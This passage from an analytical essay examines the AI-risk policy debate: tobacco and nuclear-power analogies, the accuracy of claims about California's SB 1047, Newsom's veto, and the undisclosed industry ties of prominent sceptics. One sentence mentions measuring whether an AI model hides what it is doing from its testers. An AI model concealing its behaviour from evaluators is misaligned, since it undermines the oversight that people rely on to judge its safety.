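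Oreskes first became suspicious because the physicists were arguing outside their field, and in business magazines instead of scientific journals. These signs are little use in the AI debate, because LeCun and Ng know the subject as well as almost anyone, and both camps make their case in podcasts and newspapers.

### Andreessen's nuclear argument

Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. In his techno-optimist manifesto of October 2023, he wrote that the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe, was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. He called the result perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. Nucleation Capital (2023), a venture fund for nuclear companies, reposted a passage in which he recalled President Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 and said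 that Nixon was right.

Marc Andreessen applied the nuclear analogy to AI in a talk the same year. According to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*, he told his audience that fifty years of precaution "did not work well for the technology it was invented for". Fortune (2023) quotes him describing a "hysterical freakout" over AI that had reached Washington and Brussels. In the manifesto he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology, and 404 Media reports his claim that impeding AI "is a form of murder".

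If AI would cure diseases, then delaying it lets people die who could have lived. Nuclear power illustrates this risk. Utilities that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal and gas, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have, so someone who opposed a reactor in 1975 to protect the public may have harmed it. The tobacco comparison leaves out this risk, because if cigarettes had been harmless, a country that discouraged them would have lost very little.

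Andreessen's history is shakier. Historians usually trace the precautionary principle to German clean-air policy in the early 1970s, so nuclear power was at most one of its targets. Regulation also didn't stop reactor building by itself. *American Dynamism*, published by Andreessen's firm a16z, attributes the end of reactor building in the 1980s to "complex reasons" and says that success depends mostly on project management, financing and policy. Policy was one of the reasons. In 1976 California stopped allowing new reactors until somebody solved the problem of radioactive waste. But a company can also lose interest in a reactor because it runs years late or because electricity demand grows more slowly than forecast.

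The economist John Quiggin (2023) thought Andreessen had picked the wrong technology. He pointed out that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as the capacity of all existing nuclear plants, and that governments had supported solar generously at the start. He attributed Andreessen's preference for nuclear to "rightwing culture war politics", which is the same sort of guess about motives that Andreessen makes about his opponents.

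People who warned about reactors were also sometimes right. Between 1958 and 1964, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) tried to build a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. FoundSF's *Battle for Bodega Bay* calls the dispute the first significant citizens' battle over nuclear power. The opponents lost in court, but PG&E withdrew in late 1964 after it became clear that the reactors would sit over the San Andreas Fault.

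### Oil and gas money in the anti-nuclear movement

Some defenders of nuclear power go further than Andreessen and say that its competitors funded efforts to make people afraid of it. If they are right, the nuclear case is the reverse of the tobacco one, because an industry funded alarm about a rival's product rather than doubt about the dangers of its own. AI sceptics would then have a precedent for their suspicion of rich donors.

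The best-known version of the charge is in *Robert O. Anderson* (Adams, 2013). Rod Adams, a former submarine engineer who campaigns for nuclear power, wrote that Robert O. Anderson, head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (ARCO), gave the conservationist David Brower $200,000 in 1970 to start Friends of the Earth. Adams took the figure from a book by F. William Engdahl. RPMA Networks' *Founded for oil money by a nuclear opponent* reports $80,000 in 1969, so the sum is uncertain, but Brower's biographer Tom Turner also accepts that Anderson made a major contribution.

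But Brower's opinion came before the money. According to FoundSF's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, he was already worried about the safety of nuclear power during the Bodega Bay fight, when he was executive director of the Sierra Club, a large American conservation group. The club's board opposed that plant only because it would spoil the scenery. In May 1966 the board voted 9 to 1 to let PG&E build its next plant at Diablo Canyon in order to save the Nipomo Dunes, further down the coast (Sierra Club, 1967). Brower denounced the bargain in February 1967. Members backed the board in two votes, and in 1969 the club asked Brower to resign, partly over money and partly over nuclear power.

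Adams's account also does poorly on the direction test. Friends of the Earth soon won an injunction against the plan for the Alaska oil pipeline, a major ARCO project. In Atomic Insights' *Atomic Show #256*, Adams reports Turner saying that Anderson gave nothing more after that. Adams suspects the delay did the oil companies no harm, and that they were happy to build the pipeline above ground because it was cheaper. Perhaps, but a donor who wanted to use a group against nuclear power would hardly have chosen one that immediately sued over his own pipeline.

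Adams soon lost his best evidence of a motive. He had written that President Eisenhower sent Anderson to Saudi Arabia in 1956 to warn the king that nuclear energy could make oil worthless. Peter Bradford, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, pointed out that the envoy was a different Robert Anderson, who later became Treasury secretary. The day after his article appeared, Adams accepted in an update to Atomic Insights' *Smoking Gun Part 8* that Bradford was most likely right. That was a good response by the accuracy test, but he kept his conclusion.

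Bradford also recalled that ARCO had substantial investments in nuclear fuel. Adams had found an obituary saying that Anderson favoured nuclear power, but dismissed it because it is easy to favour something in public while working against it in private. That is true, but if opposing nuclear power would have proved the plot and supporting it proves nothing, then Anderson's stated views can't count as evidence for Adams. Adams also has a stake, as managing partner of Nucleation Capital, the fund that reposted Andreessen's manifesto.

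Anderson, an oilman, made a gift that helped Brower, a sincere opponent of nuclear power, set up a new organisation. The gift may have mattered a good deal and, like the cigarette companies' choice of Little, could have amplified an existing opinion. But nobody has shown that Anderson chose Brower for his views on reactors, and Turner couldn't explain the gift.

The gas industry's donations to the Sierra Club were far larger and are much better documented. According to the Time magazine report that broke the story, excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ 2012), the club took more than $25 million from the industry between 2007 and 2010 for its campaign against coal. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of Chesapeake Energy. Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, an account by its executive director Michael Brune, puts the total at more than $26 million from people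 or subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake. Brune learned of the donations after he took over in 2010, and the board then ended them. The club says it turned down another $30 million.

This money can't explain the club's opposition to nuclear power. The board adopted that position in December 1974 (Sierra Club, *Nuclear Power*, 1974), 33 years before the first payment. The gas industry had an obvious interest in a campaign against coal, but even the pro-nuclear Atomic Insights says that the campaign already existed.

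A better charge is that the money made the Sierra Club softer on gas, a concern Time raised, and that the club wasn't candid with its members. Shortly before the story broke, the club was still insisting that it took no money from gas companies and never would, according to Hot Air's *Natural Gas lobby in bed with the Sierra Club?* (2012). The donations had ended by then, so it was accurate to say that the club wasn't taking gas money. But the judges in the tobacco case said this sort of half-truth could amount to fraud if the speaker meant it to mislead.

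### How well the comparisons fit

| | Cigarettes | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did experts agree on the danger? | Not fully in 1954, yes by 1964 | Never agreed that reactors were too dangerous to build | Divided over catastrophe |
| Had the harm been measured? | Yes, in deaths from lung cancer | Rare accidents, few deaths in normal running | Some incidents, no catastrophe |
| Who had private knowledge? | The companies | Utilities and government agencies | Mostly the companies |
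| Who had more money? | The companies | The builders, though oil and coal companies were rich too | Companies and investors, some of whom warn of the danger |
| Did the warners build the product? | No | A few had worked in government nuclear laboratories | Many did |

AI most resembles tobacco in that companies know more than outsiders about the dangers of their products. Outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released, so they depend on the company to report what it found. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against letting engineers put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may one day read their emails. If AI companies follow this advice, a search of their files could turn up very little evidence of concern even if their staff are worried.

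Funding in the AI debate fits neither analogy well. Tobacco companies were the richer side, and they delayed regulation for decades. Reactor builders were also far richer than Friends of the Earth, but they still stopped building, so the richer side doesn't always win. In the AI debate, both sides have a lot of money, and some companies have spent theirs supporting regulation.

Both comparisons are weakest in the last row. The cigarette industry in the 1950s and the nuclear industry in the 1970s insisted that their products were safe, so neither case can settle whether a builder's warning goes against the builder's interest or serves it. The nuclear industry had some dissenters, such as John Gofman, who had worked on plutonium for the atomic bomb and later became a leading opponent of nuclear power. But the heads of the reactor companies did not join him.

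People who reject the tobacco comparison usually say that scientists agree about smoking but not about AI. They argue that treating every AI researcher who isn't worried as a tobacco scientist means dismissing most of the people who understand the technology. The usual reply is that scientists had no consensus about smoking in 1954 either, and that the cigarette companies used the lack of consensus to stall for ten years.

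Both points are correct, but the second shows only that a lack of consensus doesn't make a product safe, not that a consensus is coming. Experts in the 1960s didn't agree that nuclear reactors were too dangerous to build, and they never came to agree. Someone in 1954 or 1966 who looked only at how divided the experts were could not have told which dispute would end in consensus.

Both sides could have learned more from the tobacco analogy by looking at what researchers were counting. By 1954 studies had already found more lung cancer among smokers than non-smokers, so researchers could settle the question by continuing to count cases. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, or would want to wait for the first one. But researchers can measure whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon or hides what it is doing from its testers, and these results can get worse or better long before anyone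 dies. AI companies hold much of that evidence, so a sceptic who wants proof and an advocate who thinks proof is coming both have a reason to want it published.

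## What opponents of SB 1047 said, checked against the bill

Most accusations that AI sceptics mislead the public are hard to check because they concern dangers that nobody has measured. Accusations about SB 1047 are an exception because the bill's text was published. Anyone can compare what people claimed about the bill with its clauses, and see whether they corrected themselves when they were wrong. The results are evidence about how honestly each side described the bill, but much weaker evidence about who is right on the danger.

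### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put its main duties on developers of "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it protected employees who reported dangers.

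Much of the argument was about earlier wording of the bill. The venture capital firm a16z criticised the 3 July text at length, which is reproduced in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Legislators changed several of the disputed clauses in August. LegiScan lists twelve versions of the bill. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training an existing model further on additional data.

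| | Text of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | At least 3×10^25 operations, at any cost | At least 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Yearly compliance document | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
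| Shutdown duty | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fines of up to 10 percent of computing cost, 30 percent for repeats | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations that cause harm or theft, or threaten public safety |

### Jail for developers

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, wrote to legislators opposing the bill, and about 140 AI startups signed the letter. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, they claimed that the perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

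The July text did require the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, as Wiener (2024) pointed out on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count.

On 2 August, a16z's chief legal officer replied in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), conceding that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". The firm still objected that officers would have to swear to vague judgments, such as how much harm a model "may reasonably" cause, and might be prosecuted for leaving out some remote danger. Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) that prosecutors would have to prove the officer knew the statement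 was false, and that they rarely bring such cases. It also mentioned a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause.

Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. a16z's own wording, that the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability" on developers, was true of the July text, but the firm used it misleadingly. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview a16z published on 19 June, its partner Anjney Midha went on to attack criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", which no clause created. Some other opponents were more careful. The venture capital trade association NVCA (2024) warned of possible imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", which is close to what the clause said, although its letter also quoted a formula for fines that the July text had already replaced. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers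 at risk*, published by the teaching company deeplearning.ai, called the perjury clause scary but noted that taking expert advice would help developers show they had not intended to lie.

### Proof that a model is harmless

Midha also said the bill set an impossible standard by demanding proof that a model "can't possibly be used" for any of the dangerous purposes it defined. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which its text said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *Lies and deception* that those words were already in the bill when Midha spoke. Brookings lists the claim among four significant misrepresentations.

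Wiener didn't mention Midha's claim in his July letter. In August, a16z's lawyer quoted the definition to make a different complaint, that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it was not. That was a fair point. Legislators then replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. The lawyer neither repeated nor withdrew Midha's claim.

An earlier draft of the bill may explain part of the confusion. It let developers claim a "limited duty exemption" before training a model. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) said this would "require" developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. That was an exaggeration, because the draft on LegiPlex allowed developers to seek the exemption but did not require them to. Legislators dropped the exemption in the amendments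 of 20 June, the day after a16z published the interview.

### Startups

Brookings thought the most widespread misrepresentation was that the bill applied directly to startups, small businesses and academics. This claim had been more accurate in the spring, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a draft that covered models above the computing threshold and others defined more loosely. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that the looser category, models of "similar performance", depended on benchmarks that the bill did not define. That draft could have applied to a small company that found a cheap way to match a big one. By mid-June, a model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing to be covered.

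Midha dismissed the new cost floor as unclear, asking whether it included data, researchers' salaries or human feedback. The bill largely settled this by counting the computing power used in training, priced at average cloud rates when training began. He also argued that falling computing costs would soon bring many small developers under the bill. That would have been true of a threshold based only on the number of operations, but the bill also had a cost floor, so cheaper computing made models less likely to be covered.

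In August a16z gave three further reasons for opposing the bill, including a claim that early-stage startups "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, which is different from spending it on computing for a single model. But the bill exempted models that were cheap to train, whatever the size of the company, so a16z may still have been right that a few well-funded startups would soon be covered. Wiener's flat statement that startups weren't covered therefore went too far.

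Another reason was that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was literally correct for the July text, although Brookings says a16z got it by misconstruing the definition of a developer. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer if it used at least 3×10^25 operations, whatever the cost. At prices that put 10^26 operations at $100 million, that much fine-tuning would have cost $30 million, and the figure would have fallen as computing got cheaper. The August amendment added the $10 million floor. To show how common such cases were, a16z cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations, from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI, but the fine-tuning clause didn't apply to these models because the companies had trained them from scratch.

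The last reason was wrong. The bill's duties fell on developers, and someone who modified a model without heavy fine-tuning was not a developer. a16z had concluded that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill's definition of a "derivative" included any modified copy.

### Open source and the kill switch

a16z and others said the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off a model that strangers have already downloaded. Wiener replied that the duty had always been limited to models in the developer's possession, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

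The July text did not make clear whether a full shutdown had to include copies outside the developer's control. As a16z's lawyer pointed out, its definition covered "a covered model" without qualification and limited only derivatives to those the developer controlled. But the bill also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would seem to fall under the limit. Brookings called the question ambiguous, and the August text settled it by applying the limit to covered models too. The opponents had found a real drafting fault, but "kill" was much too strong, since the clause's author said it meant something else and then changed it.

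The bill could still have discouraged companies from releasing their most powerful models openly. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was not reasonable care. Existing negligence law might already lead to the same result, and informed people could differ in their predictions of how much the bill would have added.

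### Leaving California

Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would escape the bill, giving developers a reason to move. Wiener replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, as California's privacy law does. a16z answered that the bill had no such clause. a16z was right about the wording, because the bill's definition of a developer mentioned neither California nor doing business there. But the bill didn't exempt companies outside the state either, and a court would have had to decide how far it reached.

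The forecasts of an exodus were weaker. a16z cited Apple and Meta, which had announced that they would withhold some AI features from the European Union because of its rules. Representative Zoe Lofgren also cited Meta in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Those cases suggest that a company may withhold a product, but not that it would move its engineers. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that it would not stifle progress. Because the bill was vetoed, neither forecast could be tested.

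### Supporters' claims and polls

Wiener's letter also contains a serious error. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The July text of the bill allowed fines for any violation from 2026, even if no harm occurred. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had already listed the fines separately from the remedies that required harm or an imminent threat. Wiener must have known about this power, because he was reluctant, in Lovely's account, to remove it when Anthropic asked.

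a16z made the opposite omission. Its August letter warned that the attorney general could have a model shut down or deleted, and left out that a court could order this only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety.

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* repeated Wiener's mistake in a milder form. It said that developers could owe damages only if a model caused mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something equally grave, but even the final text allowed fines for violations that caused much smaller harm. Brookings also overstated the August change when it said the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. In the final text, that condition limits the fines, and a separate line lets the attorney general seek an injunction without meeting it.

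Opponents in Congress misread the bill as well. Lofgren and several colleagues wrote to Newsom that it forced companies to follow voluntary federal guidance, but the relevant clause says that developers "shall consider" it.

The polls were no more reliable. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that 77 percent of Californians supported the bill. That figure came from a poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. It measured support for making companies test AI models for safety risks, which is easier to favour than a particular bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll, in which 28 percent were in favour and 46 percent against after being warned of large fines for small startups. Few respondents can have read the bill, so both polls mostly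 measured reactions to the pollsters' descriptions. Neither is good evidence for the "massive public outcry" opponents claimed or the popular mandate supporters claimed.

### Critics without an obvious stake

Not everyone who opposed SB 1047 stood to lose money from it. Lovely, who accuses a16z of lying, names two writers, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, as good-faith critics. In May Wiener (2024) himself acknowledged "thoughtful, good faith concerns" among the complaints on social media. Brookings says the 16 May version needed fixing because it kept a developer liable for its model even if someone else altered it indefinitely. It also treats whether to regulate models or their uses as a real disagreement. A model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, which favours regulating uses. But a stolen or freely released model can be put to any use, and the bill was written with that in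 mind.

Some critics with no financial stake also made inaccurate claims about the bill. Researchers at Caltech signed a letter that treated the safety standard as a demand for near-certainty, which they called "virtually impossible". An open letter from University of California academics repeated the claim that the shutdown requirement would devastate open source. Both groups may have relied on an earlier draft, either by reading it themselves or by trusting colleagues who had.

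Opponents also gave their claims more authority by citing one another. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup a16z had backed, made the kill-switch argument in Fortune. According to Lovely, Representative Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and the members of Congress in her statement against the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and those members in its own letter. The four objections on that point were therefore not fully independent.

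### The campaign

a16z launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, and Midha urged listeners to phone theirs. Transformer reports that Google, IBM and Meta had objections of their own, and that every major AI company either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did. Both a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, and both owned stakes in OpenAI. Lovely adds that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

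The bill's supporters were organised too, through the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and helped shape the bill, had cofounded a company that tests AI systems.

There is no reliable total for what either side spent. California requires companies that hire lobbyists to report their overall lobbying spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. The reports also mostly exclude spending on websites, podcasts and opinion articles. The opponents' best documented asset is access to the governor's circle, and nobody has published an estimate of its monetary value.

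### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about where the technology was heading. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

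Newsom repeated none of the false claims in his veto message, and he didn't mention jail, impossible proof or the kill switch. The campaign's main theme was that the bill would hit small developers, as a16z said, but Newsom's main objection was that it left them out. He did share the arguable part of the industry's case, including NVCA's complaint that the bill regulated the technology broadly instead of specific high-risk applications.

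His claim that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system was not entirely fair. The duties did apply to the whole model, but they required developers to guard against disasters, not mistakes in everyday use. The bill also required the state to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, which partly addressed his worry that it couldn't adapt.

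Many supporters did not believe the stated reasons. The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that he did not "buy for a second" that Newsom found the bill too narrow, and thought a political calculation more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* repeats theories that Pelosi opposed the bill because of her investments or to hurt Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter, and calls the second "even more conspiratorial". Nobody has produced evidence for either. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that after the veto Newsom announced he would work with Li and other experts on rules for AI. This suggests he valued the opinion of a prominent opponent, but he might have chosen her for her reputation alone.

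The campaign's effect on the legislature is easier to see. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, before most of the campaign had begun (Fortune, 2024). The final Senate vote was 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition grew while the bill's clauses were weakened, but the bill still passed easily. Brookings thinks the false claim about certainty probably helped remove "reasonable assurance". It attributes the limit on enforcement before any harm occurs to Anthropic, which had openly asked for the change.

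Showing that the campaign caused the veto would require evidence from inside the governor's office, such as meeting records, staff memos about the bill or early drafts of the veto message. A memo that repeated the jail claim would be strong evidence that misinformation mattered, as would an aide's account that Newsom had planned to sign until the lobbyists called. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month of the veto. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener on the same subject, which the state Senate had passed 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025). These decisions are consistent with an honest dislike of SB 1047, but also with waiting until the industry objected less.

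### Inaccuracy and bad faith

Lovely says opponents chose "their personal profits" over the truth. Their errors do all favour their own interests, but this is weak evidence of dishonesty, because sincere partisans also make errors that favour their own side. Wiener misdescribed the enforcement clause of his own bill in a way that made the bill look better, and few people would call him a fraud for it. The bill went through twelve versions in seven months, so some opponents were probably repeating claims that had been closer to true a few weeks earlier.

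How people respond to a correction is better evidence, and a16z's record on this is mostly poor. In November 2023 the firm told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the black box problem, which is that nobody can see why an AI model gives a particular answer. An expert at Google DeepMind said this was massively against the scientific consensus. Martin Casado, an a16z partner, retracted the claim, but Lovely found it still pinned to the top of his Twitter page months later. On SB 1047, the firm's lawyer dropped the claim about proof and conceded most of the point about perjury, but defended other claims that the bill's text contradicted. The firm has never added a correction to Midha's interview.

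To prove deception in the tobacco case, the government had to show what the people who made the statements knew, and no comparable record from a16z or Y Combinator is public. The evidence so far supports a charge of recklessness. A firm with more than $35 billion in committed capital and a legal department could have checked a definition before asking voters to phone their representatives. Midha first advised those voters to read the bill, which he said was not very long, but the July text contained a sentence that contradicted him.

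## Jobs and investments of prominent AI risk sceptics

It was easy to see that a16z had money at stake in the fight over SB 1047, because venture capital firms advertise their investments. Other sceptics spoke as scientists or public officials, and their stakes were harder to see. The table lists the main industry ties of six of them, from company announcements, government ethics papers and press reports. Personal shareholdings are mostly private, so the figures usually show the size of the company or fund rather than the person's stake.

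| Person | Position and tie | Date and size | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta, then founder of an AI startup | Meta from 2013 to 2025; startup worth about $3 billion | Yes, he spoke under his title |
| Andrew Ng | Runs AI Fund, which finances startups; director of Amazon | First fund of $175 million in 2018; Amazon board from April 2024 | Announced, but missing from some press coverage |
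| Fei-Fei Li | Cofounder of World Labs, an AI startup | $230 million raised by September 2024 | Missing from her article against SB 1047 |
| Martin Casado | General partner at a16z | Since 2016; personal share not public | Yes |
| Jensen Huang | Cofounder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia | Over 3 percent of the company, worth more than $100 billion | Yes, in stock-market filings |
| David Sacks | Cofounder of the venture firm Craft Ventures; government adviser | 708 technology investments, at least 449 with ties to AI | Partly, through ethics waivers |

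### Ties that everyone knew about

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he criticised SB 1047, and he usually appeared under that title. Meta lets anyone download many of its models, so it stood to lose from any rule that discouraged open release. LeCun presented himself as speaking for others, saying in a remark quoted by Lovely that Meta would be fine but AI startups would "just die". If that were true, his employer's interests would not explain his opposition, but Meta itself took an unusually strong position against the bill.

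Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop an alternative to the large language models behind today's chatbots. The company is worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. He is no more worried about AI now than he was at Meta, so his opinion evidently didn't depend on his salary there. But the change of job is a poor test of whether financial interests influence his views, because the new company also benefits from light regulation and from investors coming to agree with him that language models are a dead end.

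Huang has a larger financial stake in AI than anyone else in the table, since Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced models. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang has an obvious motive to disagree, since a slowdown would cut Nvidia's sales. He also has a narrower one, because Amodei has campaigned for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and those limits cost Nvidia money. However, Nvidia could also profit from Anthropic's success, since it sells chips to the company and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it.

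Casado published his case in a December 2024 essay on a16z's website, so his employer was clear to readers. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he argued that governments should write new rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. His firm owned stakes in OpenAI and Facebook, and Andreessen sat on Facebook's board.

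Casado's main point is an argument that people without a fund to protect also make, so his stake matters less than it would if he were asking readers to trust his judgement about the danger. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, helped write the academic paper that applied marginal risk to openly released models. Casper and colleagues object in a footnote that any forecast of future marginal risk will be speculative to some degree. If so, a government that waited for certainty about the next generation of models would never act. That objection applies equally to Casado and Kapoor, regardless of who pays them.

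### Ties that readers had to look up

In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (July 2024) listed three famous AI researchers who opposed the bill. She gave LeCun's job at Meta, but described Ng as the founder of Google Brain and Li as a Stanford professor. These descriptions were accurate, though Ng had left Google more than a decade earlier, and from them a reader would have recognised only LeCun as an interested party.

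Ng's main business by then was AI Fund, which helps start AI companies and owns shares in them. He had also founded deeplearning.ai, the teaching company that published one of the more careful criticisms of SB 1047. In response to the suggestion that people like him oppose all regulation, he said that there were "sensible proposals" but that this bill wasn't one of them. He told Goldman that he would love to see rules against pornographic deepfakes made without consent. So he doesn't reject every rule, but a ban on such deepfakes would cost most of AI Fund's companies nothing.

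Ng's seat on Amazon's board makes his motives harder to infer. By the time he joined, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. If Ng was right that large companies were stoking fear of AI to hold back open-source rivals, Amazon stood to gain from it. But Amazon also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. Ng therefore had conflicting interests, and accusers who mention only AI Fund are selecting the one that supports their accusation.

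On 6 August 2024 Li argued in Fortune that the bill would harm open-source AI and academic research. Nine days later Lovely pointed out that Li hadn't told Fortune's readers that a16z, which was leading the campaign against the bill, had recently backed her startup, World Labs. The company announced $230 million of funding in September, with a16z among the lead investors, though newspapers had already reported on the company.

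The bill would probably not have affected World Labs directly, because a company that had raised $230 million in total was unlikely to spend over $100 million training one model. Li's tie to the firm running the campaign was more relevant, because she was repeating its argument about the kill switch and readers took her to be independent. She does not seem to have explained the omission publicly. Her later work fits the accusation less well. In June 2025 she and two other experts, whom Newsom had asked for advice, recommended that AI developers disclose more about safety and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53.

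Lovely also looked at Zoe Lofgren, the member of Congress who wrote to Newsom against the bill. She had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Her district also covers much of Silicon Valley, so she would have heard the industry's complaints from her own voters even without the money.

### Five of seventeen authors

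On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of a risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before legislators make heavy commitments. They mentioned the dispute over the bill and warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. The paper listed only a university or research institute as the affiliation of each of its seventeen authors.

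Casper and colleagues found that five of them also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect:

| Author | Listed as | Also |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford | Cofounder of World Labs |
| Joelle Pineau | McGill | Vice president of AI research at Meta |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Cofounder of Together.ai |
| Ion Stoica | Berkeley | Cofounder of Databricks and Anyscale |
| Gaël Varoquaux | INRIA, a French research institute | Cofounder of :probabl |

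Pineau's is the most serious omission, because she was a senior manager at a company that had publicly opposed SB 1047. A legislator who saw only "McGill University" beside her name would not have known that she worked there.

In October 2024 the group added a disclaimer that several authors had affiliations it had not listed and that everyone was writing in a personal capacity. The disclaimer didn't name the authors or the companies, so readers still couldn't tell who had which ties. Casper and colleagues called the ties "conveniently hidden". The document did leave them out, but "hidden" overstates what the people did, since Stoica's role at Databricks and Pineau's at Meta were common knowledge among AI researchers. Academics also often list only their universities, as all seventeen did here, including those with nothing to declare.

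Casper and colleagues thank two of the seventeen, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions. The closest thing to a public reply came in July 2025, when all seventeen and three new colleagues published a longer version of their argument. Its acknowledgements did list outside posts, including Li's, Liang's and Stoica's companies and ties that Casper and colleagues hadn't counted. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time for Meta, Yejin Choi consulted for Nvidia, and Song and Sanmi Koyejo were involved with a company called Virtue AI. Some of these ties may have begun after the first statement.

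The longer version cited the criticism by Casper and colleagues and warned that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had misused demands for evidence. It also recommended that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to both officials and the public. On accuracy, the group corrected its omission, though it took ten months.

The records therefore prove a failure to disclose, but not that the ties produced the statement. Twelve authors with no listed ties signed the same statement as the five who had them, although this is weak evidence of independence, because people don't sign statements they disagree with. Song had also co-written a paper with Hinton and Bengio on managing extreme risks from AI. Virtue AI sells tools for testing and securing AI systems, so Song and Koyejo would probably gain from strict safety rules, and a financial motive should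 have led them to ask legislators to act quickly.

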